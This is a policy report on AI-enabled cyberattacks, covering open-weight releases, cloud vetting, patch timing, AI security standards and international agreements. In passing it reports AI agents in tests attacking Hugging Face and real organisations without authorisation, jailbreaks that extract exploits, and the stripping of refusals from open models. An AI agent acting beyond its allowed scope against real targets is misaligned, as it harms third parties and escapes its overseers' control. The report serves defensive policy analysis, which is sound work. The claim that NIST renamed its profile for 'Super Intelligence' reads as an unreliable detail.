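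Two events in 2026 could reasonably lead a foreign government to conclude that its country's defences should not depend entirely on American models. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, commercial models refused to analyse the logs, so Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2. In June, every user of Fable 5 lost access overnight because of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government, while anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model could keep working.

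Supporters can also argue that restrictions most affect the people who obey them. An attacker can lie about a task, buy stolen access or wait a few months, but a small company that fails Anthropic's vetting has fewer options.

The main weakness in the case for publishing model weights is that publication is irreversible. If Anthropic discovers that Mythos 5 is more dangerous than it thought, it can add a classifier or withdraw the model, but Z.ai cannot recall GLM-5.3. Defenders also need time to turn a model's findings into installed patches, while an attacker needs only one working exploit. The case for publishing is therefore strongest for models that add little to what attackers can already download. It is weakest for the first open-weight model to reach a new level of capability, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was when it matched Mythos 5 on AISI's tests.

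### Delaying open release

As a precaution, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks after announcing the model on 14 August, during which selected security partners could test it in controlled environments. It then released all 320 billion parameters under a licence that allows almost any use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Moonshot AI's deadline for releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro was about eleven days after it launched the model as an online service.

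A two-week delay before releasing a model's weights is long enough to discover that the model is much more dangerous than expected, but too short to fix the flaws it finds. In Anthropic's open-source scans, maintainers took an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw after receiving a report. If partners found and reported a flaw on day five of the delay, the patch would typically arrive around day 19, after the weights were public, and users would still have to install it.

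A three-month delay would do more, particularly if Z.ai gave early access to the maintainers of widely used software and to defenders who cannot get Mythos. However, Z.ai would lose customers if a competitor published first, and the delay would achieve little if a competitor's model could already do the same things. Developers could solve part of this problem by agreeing on a common test and waiting period for models that are the first to pass it, but no such agreement would bind a company that refused to join.

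### Checking who rents the computers

Once a model's weights are public, a company that runs the model for customers can still screen their requests and close their accounts. A cloud company that only rents out chips usually can't see what a customer's software is doing, though it knows who is paying and how many chips they use. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers, and a criminal could do the same on rented ones.

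The size of the best models makes such checks more useful. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3 needs about 320 gigabytes of memory and fits comfortably on one server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs about 2,800 gigabytes, or three such servers. Few criminals own equipment like that, so most would have to rent it or steal access to someone else's. Compression reduces the memory needed, and smaller models run on much cheaper machines, so the checks would work best against misuse of the newest and largest models.

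In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. An attacker could evade this rule with a stolen identity, a front company or a provider in another country. Knowing who customers are also reveals little about what they plan to do. The Epoch AI researchers who told GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox could have passed any identity check beforehand, and so could a criminal with a clean record.

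The checks would still make attackers spend more and leave more evidence for investigators. A reasonable version would apply to large rentals and to hosted models doing sustained exploit work, where the provider could ask for proof that the customer has permission. Checking everyone who rents a single chip would burden many students and small companies and take away some of the privacy that makes open-weight models attractive to hospitals.

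### Repairing faster while the lead lasts

None of these measures keeps the capability from attackers permanently, so their value depends on what defenders do with the delay. Fasano and colleagues credit Project Glasswing with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had comparable models. Finding vulnerabilities helps only if people fix them, and by early November maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported from its open-source scans.

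The Firefox experiment suggests that even a quick release schedule can be too slow. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. Suppose a fix becomes public at a random moment in the week and reaches users with the next update. An attacker who needs 12 hours to build an exploit from the fix will be ready before the update about 93% of the time, and one who needs 48 hours will be ready about 71% of the time. Even with daily updates, an attacker who needs 12 hours would be ready before the update half the time.

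Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them sooner. For programs that update themselves, this closes most of the gap between a fix becoming public and users receiving it. Keeping fixes private is harder for open-source projects, which rely on outsiders reading new code to catch mistakes. It also helps less once models can work out a fix by comparing the finished program before and after the update, which Anthropic has shown Mythos can do with Windows.

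Faster patching helps least where owners rarely patch. SecureWorld's *Alert* quotes a warning that cheap open-weight tools will hit industrial equipment, security cameras and building controls hardest, because their owners often don't know which devices they have and seldom update them. The hospital would make better use of the next five months by taking its old scanner or heating system off the internet or moving it to a separate network, which protects it even if no patch arrives.

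## Which technical standards cover the security of AI systems?

A hospital can also reduce its risk by requiring its suppliers to meet a technical standard, a published document that describes an agreed way to make, test or manage something. It could do this when buying an AI system that decides which scans a doctor should read first, for example. Standards help because few hospitals could write good security requirements for AI on their own, and a supplier would struggle to meet a different set for every customer.

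### Who writes standards, and when they bind

ISO and IEC publish international standards through committees of experts from national standards bodies. The EU recognises CEN, CENELEC and ETSI as its three European standards bodies. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government agency that houses CAISI, publishes frameworks that companies can choose to adopt.

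Standards are voluntary unless someone requires them. A hospital can write one into a contract, so that a supplier that ignores it is in breach, and a government can require every company that bids for public work to follow one. Standards also spread through supply chains. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) recommends that companies check that their outside providers follow it too. Even voluntary guidance can put some pressure on companies if regulators use it to judge whether they took reasonable care. KPMG (2026) thinks this could happen with NIST's draft guidance on AI security.

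EU law gives some standards a stronger effect. Since 1985, many EU product laws have stated only essential requirements and left the technical details to "harmonised" standards. According to the European Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission requests a standard, one or more of the three European standards bodies write it, and the Commission reviews the result. If the Commission then cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. A company can comply in another way, but it has to prove that its way is good enough. The Cyber Resilience Act also relies on standards, and the first of these came out on 18 November, according to the Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

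The Commission can refuse to cite a standard but can't rewrite its technical content, so the experts who draft it have a lot of influence over what the law means in practice. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. When the group asked whom the experts work for, the Commission answered that it held no documents showing this. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration, according to the record published with the European Commission's reply. Two days later, the European Ombudsman still called for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The secrecy makes it hard to tell whether a vague clause reflects technical disagreement or suits the company whose employee proposed it, though it doesn't show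 that the standards are weak.

### The main texts and their status

ETSI adopted the European standard EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025. It grew out of guidelines by the British and American cyber security agencies and a British government code of practice, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Its 72 provisions cover an AI system from design to disposal. Those with "shall" are requirements and those with "should" are recommendations. For example, developers are required to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, test it for security before release and publish a policy for receiving vulnerability reports. The standard doesn't specify whether that policy must cover jailbreaks, so Google could probably comply while continuing to exclude them.

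ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. According to an online summary titled *ISO/IEC 42001*, it contains 38 controls and leaves technical security to ISO/IEC 27001, a general standard on information security. Accredited bodies can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001. Certification shows a customer, such as a hospital, that its supplier has orderly procedures, but not that the supplier's model resists attack.

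The second standard, ISO/IEC 27090, covers attacks on AI systems. ISO/IEC published it on 14 October as *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026). According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a practitioner's review, the standard describes at least a dozen types of attack, with about a page on the consequences of each and how to detect and limit it. They include model theft and poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. The standard offers guidance rather than requirements, so an auditor has little to certify.

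NIST's text is further from completion. Megas and Cuthill of NIST, with colleagues mostly from MITRE, published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, on 16 December 2025. It builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a list of outcomes for organisations to aim for, such as keeping an inventory of their software and systems. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* explains that the draft suggests AI-related considerations for those outcomes. NIST has since changed "AI" in the profile's name to "SI", for "Super Intelligence". According to its *Cyber SI Profile* page, NIST is still reviewing comments almost a year after publishing the draft. Farmer and Abutouq, in *Cybersecurity Insight*, describe a further public draft as the next step.

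The standards for the EU's AI Act are also late. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated this October, lists the delay among the reasons lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. High-risk systems include some used as safety components of products. By October, CEN and CENELEC had published one of the standards, on quality management. The security standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), or prEN 18282, is a draft that went out for comment in May. A standards catalogue lists its publication date as 12 January 2027.

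That draft is meant for high-risk systems, although others can use it. By October, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models such as Mythos or Astra. It points their developers to the Code of Practice instead, but following the Code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. The standards with the most legal force therefore don't cover the models that are best at hacking.

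### Most of the texts protect the AI system

A security standard for AI could protect an AI system from attackers, help people use AI to defend other systems, or stop a model from being used to attack someone else. The table gives one provision from each text and shows how far the text covers the second and third of these purposes.

| Text | Example of a provision | Using AI in defence | Preventing attacks on others |
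|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Developers shall "put proportionate protections in place" for confidential model weights | Not covered | Developers should tell users which uses are prohibited |
| NIST draft profile | Keep an inventory of software and systems, taking AI into account | One of three focus areas | Covers resisting AI-enabled attacks, not stopping a model from assisting them |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Assess and document how an AI system could affect society | Not specifically covered | Only if the company's own assessment includes cyberattacks |
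| ISO/IEC 27090 | Advice on detecting and limiting model theft | Not covered | Not covered |
| prEN 18282 (draft) | Test whether the system resists poisoned training data | Outside its scope | Only if someone manipulates the system into acting against its intended use |

All five texts help to protect AI systems, directly or through good management. More of them address preventing misuse than using AI in defence, which only NIST's draft covers specifically. But that draft makes defence one of its three main subjects, whereas none of the five makes preventing misuse a main subject. Only one of ETSI's 72 provisions is about prohibited uses, and its recommendation to inform users would not deter criminals such as ransomware gangs.

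NIST's third focus area, "thwart", is addressed to organisations that might be attacked, although its name suggests preventing misuse. A hospital could follow it to prepare for more convincing phishing emails, but the developer of the model that wrote them would not have to do anything differently.

The gap probably reflects who asks for standards. A company that buys an AI system is harmed if someone poisons or steals it, so it has a reason to demand protection and can do so in its contract with the developer. The victim of an exploit written by that system usually has no such contract. Company safety frameworks and the EU's Code of Practice do address this danger, but the frameworks are each company's own rules and the Code is not a standard.

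Protecting a model partly overlaps with preventing its misuse. The European draft defines direct prompt injection as giving a system crafted instructions that influence its behaviour "contrary to its intended use". A jailbreak that gets Fable 5 to write an exploit seems to fit this definition. ETSI also requires developers to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks, including inputs crafted to produce unintended results.

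Both provisions depend on what the developer intended, though. A model built to write exploits for anyone who asked would be working as intended when it helped a criminal. Criminals also don't need to trick some models into helping. If a criminal asks GLM-5.2 for an exploit and gets one, the request does not count as an attack on the model under these standards.

The texts are also poorly suited to agents that act without permission. ETSI requires developers to keep development work in separate environments with minimal privileges. Its stated reason is to prevent leaks of private training data, though the same barriers can also help contain agents. ETSI only recommends that developers monitor how their models behave, so running OpenAI's July tests without monitors would at most have gone against a recommendation.

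### Following one control through two standards

Standards can differ greatly in how precisely they cover logging, the automatic recording of what a system does. ETSI's main requirement is a single sentence that requires the organisation operating the system to log "system and user actions" to support security compliance, investigations and the repair of vulnerabilities. It lets the operator decide which actions to record and how long to keep the records.

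CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft numbered prEN 18229-1, is mostly about logging. It puts the main duty on the provider, the company that sells the system, which must build in the ability to automatically record events such as changes in the system's inputs, accuracy or security status. The provider must also consider what harm the system could do. If the harm would be irreversible, the logs must last until someone can identify it and trace its cause.

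Suppose the hospital's system gives low priority to a scan that shows an early tumour, and doctors find the cancer 18 months later. Under the European draft, the logs should still exist, so investigators could check whether the system malfunctioned or someone tampered with it. A hospital that followed only ETSI's standard could have deleted the logs after a month and argued that it had complied.

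The two standards also differ in how someone would check compliance. ETSI has separate guidance for assessing systems against its standard, but the hospital or an assessor would still have to decide whether the logs were good enough. The European draft is closer to a pass-or-fail test. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was working, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market. An inspector could choose a date and ask the provider for that reconstruction. The AI Act gives such checks legal force for high-risk systems, and following the standard would count as evidence of compliance with the Act once the Commission had cited the standard.

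More precise logging might still miss a cyberattack, because the European draft concentrates on harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. It covers damage to property or critical infrastructure only if that damage could harm people in one of these ways. A provider could follow the draft carefully and still not record what an investigator would need after an AI agent stole money from a bank.

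ETSI's rule on model weights is as open to interpretation as its rule on logging. The "proportionate" protection it requires could mean a locked server room at one company and hardware limits on outgoing data at another. RAND's five security levels are more useful because each is defined by the kinds of attacker it should stop.

### Are standards too slow for AI?

The committee behind ISO/IEC 27090 began work in 2022 and finished about four years later. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months. If that rate had held throughout the committee's work, the length would have grown 64-fold. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090* attributes ISO's slowness to the effort needed to reach consensus. A developer that releases a model every few months could reasonably conclude that its own security team will always be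 ahead of the committee.

A standard is useful partly because it stays the same. A hospital comparing two suppliers' audits needs to know that both auditors checked the same things. Contracts also have to refer to a particular edition, and assessors need time to learn it. Much of the content ages slowly as well. Companies needed inventories, access controls and incident plans before ChatGPT, and they will need them for next year's models. The NCSC's account of this autumn's attacks also suggests that old advice still provides most of the protection when people follow it.

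The precise parts of a standard go out of date quickly. A standard that required developers to measure hacking ability with ExploitBench would have lost much of its value by September, when OpenAI's Astra scored 100%. ETSI avoided this problem by keeping its standard general, although this led to vague wording such as "proportionate protections". Staying general probably also helped ETSI work fast. It published an earlier version as a technical specification in April 2025 and the full European standard eight months later.

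CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that, to save time, the two organizations will skip the final vote on a standard if the public comment stage has a positive result, and deal with the comments in the next version. An error that someone points out during the comment stage could therefore remain in the published standard. This is reasonable if the alternative is no standard at all and the next version arrives soon. It is riskier once a standard has legal force, because companies could rely on the error to show that they comply.

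A better way to combine speed and stability is for the standard to require testing but leave the tests themselves in a separate document that can be updated more often. Software flaw reporting already works roughly like this, since the ISO/IEC standards on handling flaws rarely change while the CVE catalogue grows every day. A standard on misuse could require developers to test each model before release against a current set of jailbreaks and hacking tasks, keep the results and let an outside assessor repeat the tests. A body such as CAISI or AISI could update the set every month, and keep part of it secret, without revising the standard.

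## What have states agreed or proposed on AI-enabled cyberattacks?

Governments have agreed on some rules for cyberattacks that cross borders, such as when attackers in one country use computers in a second to attack a hospital in a third. Most of these rules predate today's AI models, and they apply in the same way whatever tool the attacker uses. Technical standards apply to companies that adopt them or whose customers insist on them, but they don't oblige one government to help another.

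### The UN norms, applied to a hospital

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries agreed on eleven norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, and the General Assembly called on every state to follow them. A state that ignores a norm faces no set penalty. In July 2025 a UN working group again described the norms as voluntary and non-binding, according to IISD, a research institute.

Suppose criminals direct an AI agent to attack a foreign hospital, using a model that a company hosts in a third country. The agent gets in through the missing length check and locks the patient records. The table applies the five most relevant norms to this attack.

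| What the norm asks of a state | In the hospital case |
|---|---|
| Do not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure | The criminals' government breaches this only if it ordered the attack or knowingly helped |
| Do not knowingly let anyone use your territory for internationally wrongful acts | The criminals' government and the host country's government may both have to act once they know |
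| Respond to requests for help when malicious activity from your territory hits another state's critical infrastructure | The hospital's government can ask one of them to find the criminals and the other to get the account closed and the logs kept |
| Encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share remedies | A government that already knew about the flaw should have favoured telling the maker |
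| Try to prevent the spread of malicious tools | This might cover an agent built for crime, but probably not a general-purpose model |

The norm on territory fits ordinary crime poorly because it refers to "internationally wrongful acts", which usually only a state or someone acting for it can commit, and this gang works for itself. The norm on requests for help fits better because it covers any malicious activity. A second UN expert group explained in 2021 that a government should take reasonable steps once it learns of misuse, but is not expected to monitor everything online. The host country has therefore not breached a norm just because it failed to notice one criminal account among millions.

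If the criminals ran an open-weight model on their own computers, no hosting company could close their account or keep the logs. The hospital's government would then depend almost entirely on the criminals' government.

The norms are also written for deliberate harm. In AISI's July tests, agents working for a British government body acted against real people and organisations, although no official had intended them to. If a similar accident damaged a foreign hospital, it would probably not breach a norm that depends on the words "knowingly" and "intentionally".

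### Two treaties on cybercrime

The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, requires its parties to make hacking a crime, preserve electronic evidence when another party asks, and keep a contact point open around the clock. The Cybercrime Convention Committee's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of 2 June, including the United States but not Russia or China.

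A request for logs that spends two months passing between ministries arrives too late if the hosting company deletes its logs after 30 days. A newer protocol to the convention would let police ask a foreign company directly for a customer's details. By June, only Costa Rica, Hungary, Japan and Serbia had ratified it, one short of the five ratifications it needs to take effect. Another 48 countries had signed without ratifying, including the United States, where many leading AI developers have their headquarters.

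The UN Convention against Cybercrime could reach countries that stayed out of the Budapest Convention. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime says it opened for signature on 25 October 2025 and will take effect once 40 states have joined. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatures but only three ratifications by 4 December. The United States has not signed. The signatories include China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Britain and the EU, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*.

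The three countries that have ratified it are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. All three opted out of the clause that lets countries take disputes to the International Court of Justice. If one of them ignored a request about the hospital, the hospital's government could complain but could not use that clause to sue.

Both treaties still apply when an attacker uses AI. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) point out in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that the UN convention is technologically neutral, so it covers hacking with an AI agent. Both treaties also cover people who supply hacking tools, but only tools designed or adapted mainly for crime. These could include a chatbot built for ransomware gangs, but not Claude or Astra.

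Some governments want to add to the UN convention, and they will discuss a possible protocol in January. Russia has proposed an offence covering the criminal use of AI, along with a catch-all offence for other unlawful acts that cause substantial harm through computer systems. China wants to criminalise deliberately spreading false information with AI. Its proposals would also make some service providers liable if they "should have known" that criminals were using their services. That rule could apply to AI companies if hosting a model counted as technical support.

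The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want evidence of a gap before anyone creates new offences. They have the better argument on cyberattacks, because hacking a hospital is already a crime in most countries and the hospital's government lacks help from abroad. Propp also sees the January meeting as an opening for Russia to seek more control over information. Vague offences could endanger security researchers too. Azerbaijan has limited its hacking offence to people who get past security measures with dishonest or criminal intent, but the convention does not require other members to do so.

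### What the existing forums have done about AI

The UN now has a permanent forum on cyber security, the Global Mechanism, which replaced a series of temporary groups. The last of these had no mandate to address AI, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*. That group's final report mentioned AI, but mainly the need to keep AI systems and their training data secure.

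AI has come up more directly in the new forum, the UN's Global Mechanism. At its first session in March, Chile listed AI and the automation of cyber operations among the emerging challenges, according to the UN transcript *First Organizational Session of the new Global Mechanism*. One of the Mechanism's thematic groups covers emerging threats and the effects of new technology, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. The groups were due to meet from 7 to 11 December, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The Mechanism's chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, also co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and her dual role may help connect the two subjects.

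The Mechanism works slowly. It holds one full meeting a year, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*, while AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models can complete grows about sixfold each year. Its members also disagree about what it should produce. In July Russia called for legally binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAIIS, a Russian association. Many Western governments would rather apply the existing norms and international law. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, writes that new technology and rivalry between the great powers have outpaced the work on norms.

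The Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in 2024, deals with companies that sell spyware and other hacking tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement is also meant to control this trade. The Process's 2025 code of practice recommends that states regulate the market and use such tools responsibly. The code could cover a company that sold an AI attack agent, but it fits a general-purpose model less well. In January, governments, companies and nonprofits were also weighing voluntary rules for the sellers, according to ThreatCluster (2026), a site that collects security reports.

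So far the code seems to have had little effect. A Ukrainian study found little evidence that any signatory had changed its behaviour, according to the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026*. Britain's NCSC says the number of countries that have bought commercial intrusion software has risen from 80 in 2023 to about 100, according to SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End* (2026). Many of those purchases may predate the code, so the increase is weak evidence about whether the code can work.

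Government institutes that test AI models formed an international network in 2024. Its ten initial members included the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In 2025 members ran a joint test of AI agents, part of which covered cybersecurity. The network can make test results easier to compare, but it has no power over developers.

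In 2023, the G7 group of rich democracies published the Hiroshima code, a voluntary code for AI developers. It asks developers to assess whether their models could help find and exploit vulnerabilities. Most frontier developers already do this, though the G7 has no way to penalise one that stops.

The United States and China have made two narrower promises to each other, neither of which prohibits using an AI agent to attack a hospital. In 2015 they agreed not to steal trade secrets through hacking for commercial gain. Security companies then saw fewer Chinese intrusions, but the decline had begun before the deal, and the US government later accused China of breaking it. The two countries held their first official talks on AI in 2024, and that November their leaders agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

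### The Paris Call

On 9 November French President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, some of whom signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories: six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. The declaration stayed open for signature, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one of the ten companies, Sakana AI of Japan.

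According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Z.ai and Moonshot AI, which make the leading open-weight models for hacking, are on neither list.

The signatories commit to a common framework for testing frontier models that focuses particularly on misuse, including cyber misuse. They also agree to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promise to be able to shut down the models they control, even during training and internal use. This commitment goes further than many safeguards, which begin only at release, and would apply to tests like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

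Most usefully for defenders, signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and on early signs of serious harm. This could be a large improvement on California's SB 53, which leaves out many near misses. But signatories promise only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", so hospitals and developers have no new channel for raising an alarm.

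Other promises are similarly open to interpretation. Developers support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked means of enforcement. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text list verification as an urgent priority, but the Canadian text does not. None of the three specifies who would verify what.

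The declaration may still make later agreements easier. In the same document, governments and developers have accepted that control over a model matters before its release and acknowledged the danger of people removing an open-weight model's refusals. According to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026), Britain now wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, where both the United States and China are members.

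### The UN call for a global framework

Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a broader appeal at an AI safety summit in Barbados. He called on all member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

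The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries needed common ways to "evaluate and verify risks", and that the companies building AI had to be accountable (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). He separately called for a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, but did not say that the AI framework had to be a treaty.

The UN can include countries that the Paris Call left out. The summit in Barbados also discussed shared regional pools of computing power, which matter to countries that cannot test a frontier model on their own. But a year is very little time for a body with 193 members. In September, the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) noted that governments and companies do not agree on the risks, the safeguards or who should set them. A short text on testing and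 incident reports seems possible by November 2027, but working oversight seems much less likely.

### Four possible designs

The proposals combine four kinds of agreement, which differ in how much they ask of states.

| Design | What states would do | How it might help the hospital | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared incident alerts | Pass on warnings about attacks and near misses, and get companies to do the same | Other hospitals could block the same attack | Nobody sees most requests to open-weight models |
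| Common testing | Have their institutes run the same tests and publish comparable results | Officials would know in advance that a model could run such an attack | A test does not restrict anyone |
| Limits on targets | Promise to keep their own AI agents away from hospitals and similar targets | It would rule out an attack by a state | Criminals promise nothing, and states can deny involvement |
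| Treaty with verification | Accept binding limits and let others check them | It could slow the spread of the strongest models | Checking is difficult, and negotiations take years |

Alerts are the easiest measure to start. Hugging Face announced July's break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible. It might have found out sooner if every developer had received the technical traces on the first day and searched its own logs. The UN already keeps a directory of official contact points that governments could use for urgent warnings.

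The Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026) proposes a permanent network to gather evidence on such misuse. The paper argues that governments have studied what models can do more closely than what attackers do with them. AI developers see the prompts, incident response companies see the break-ins, and police hear from victims, but nobody has all three kinds of evidence. INTERPOL adds in the same paper that AI is often only one factor in a crime, so police forces need common terms before they can compare cases.

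Alerts mostly help later victims. In the fastest intrusions the paper describes, attackers took a median of 72 minutes from entering a network to taking data from it, so a warning sent hours later would be too late for the first hospital attacked.

Common testing would help governments that have no institute of their own, and it could reveal a dangerous model before its release. Testing closed models requires their developers' cooperation. Anyone can test an open-weight model once it is released, but attackers can also download it then.

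Limits on targets would mostly restate the 2015 norm on critical infrastructure. They could add an AI-specific rule, such as requiring a person to approve any action by a military or intelligence service's AI agent that might affect a hospital. Such a rule would cover accidents as well as the deliberate attacks that the norm already addresses.

### Why checking and blaming are hard

A state can count another state's missile silos from satellite photographs, but it cannot measure AI hacking ability this way, because the same model can repair a hospital's software or attack it, and a copy of the model's weights is easy to hide. Inspectors with access to a model might learn secrets about its design or about unpatched flaws. They would also have to repeat their inspections, since more training can turn a model with moderate hacking ability into a very capable one, as happened with Kimi K3.

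Verification is possible for some dual-use technologies. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of chemicals as weapons without banning chemicals that industry needs, and its inspectors visit ordinary factories. Training a new frontier model takes huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could plausibly check large data centres. But an existing model such as GLM-5.3 runs on a single server. States could therefore use inspections to learn something about who is training new frontier models, but very little about who is using existing ones.

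Limits on use raise a different problem, attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack. Investigators have to trace the computers used, identify the people behind them and find out whether a government directed the attack. The US government took seven months to publicly blame North Korea for WannaCry, and North Korea denied responsibility.

Shared AI tools could make attribution harder. Suppose investigators initially think a state's hackers and a criminal gang are equally likely to have attacked the hospital. Finding custom software that the state's hackers are 19 times as likely as the gang to use would raise the probability that the state did it to 95%. If both groups use the same AI framework, the traces investigators find might be only twice as likely to appear in an attack by the state as in one by the gang, which would raise the probability to just 67%. A government might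 reasonably impose sanctions at 95% but hesitate at 67%.

The Paris Peace Forum warns that faster attacks leave leaders less time to decide, which increases the risk that they react before they know who is responsible. If an AI agent chose to attack a hospital by itself, even correctly identifying who launched the agent would not show that anyone wanted the hospital attacked.

However, hosted models can make attribution easier, because the hosting company may have the attacker's requests, payment details and sometimes a copy of an identity document. Anthropic could draw on its own records when it blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for the 2025 espionage campaign, but other governments have little reason to accept an American company's accusation against China. A joint conclusion by institutes from several countries, after examining such logs in confidence, would be harder to dismiss.

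### Why states may resist limits, and the replies

Many governments use hacking for espionage and military operations, and the UN norms do not prohibit spying as such. A state that expects AI to improve its own operations has a reason to avoid limits, particularly if it thinks rivals would cheat. Inspections would be especially unwelcome because they could expose security flaws that an agency has kept secret for its own use. Britain signed the Paris Call but is also considering how to expand its own hacking operations. Its National Cyber Force funded RUSI's *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (2026), a collection of essays with a chapter on expanding offensive cyber capabilities through private companies.

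One reply is that states can limit targets without giving up capabilities. An intelligence service loses little by promising not to disable hospitals, and its own country's hospitals are safer if other states promise the same. The Five Eyes agencies, which have warned that AI will transform attacks, all belong to countries with a great deal to defend. But such a promise works only between states that already see some benefit in keeping it. North Korea, which the United States accuses of stealing money through hacking, has less to lose from disorder online.

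Russia argues that rules should be binding because voluntary ones are easy to ignore. They are, but a treaty would be almost as easy to ignore if nobody could prove a breach. Western governments can reasonably ask for better evidence and faster cooperation first, though their position would be stronger if more of them had ratified the protocol on electronic evidence, which they helped to write.

Governments are likely to accept cooperation against criminals more readily than limits on their own cyber operations, because they can answer a request to save a hosting company's logs or arrest a ransomware gang without giving up their offensive programmes. However, some governments tolerate gangs that attack only foreigners, and a country whose hospital is attacked is most likely to need help from those governments.
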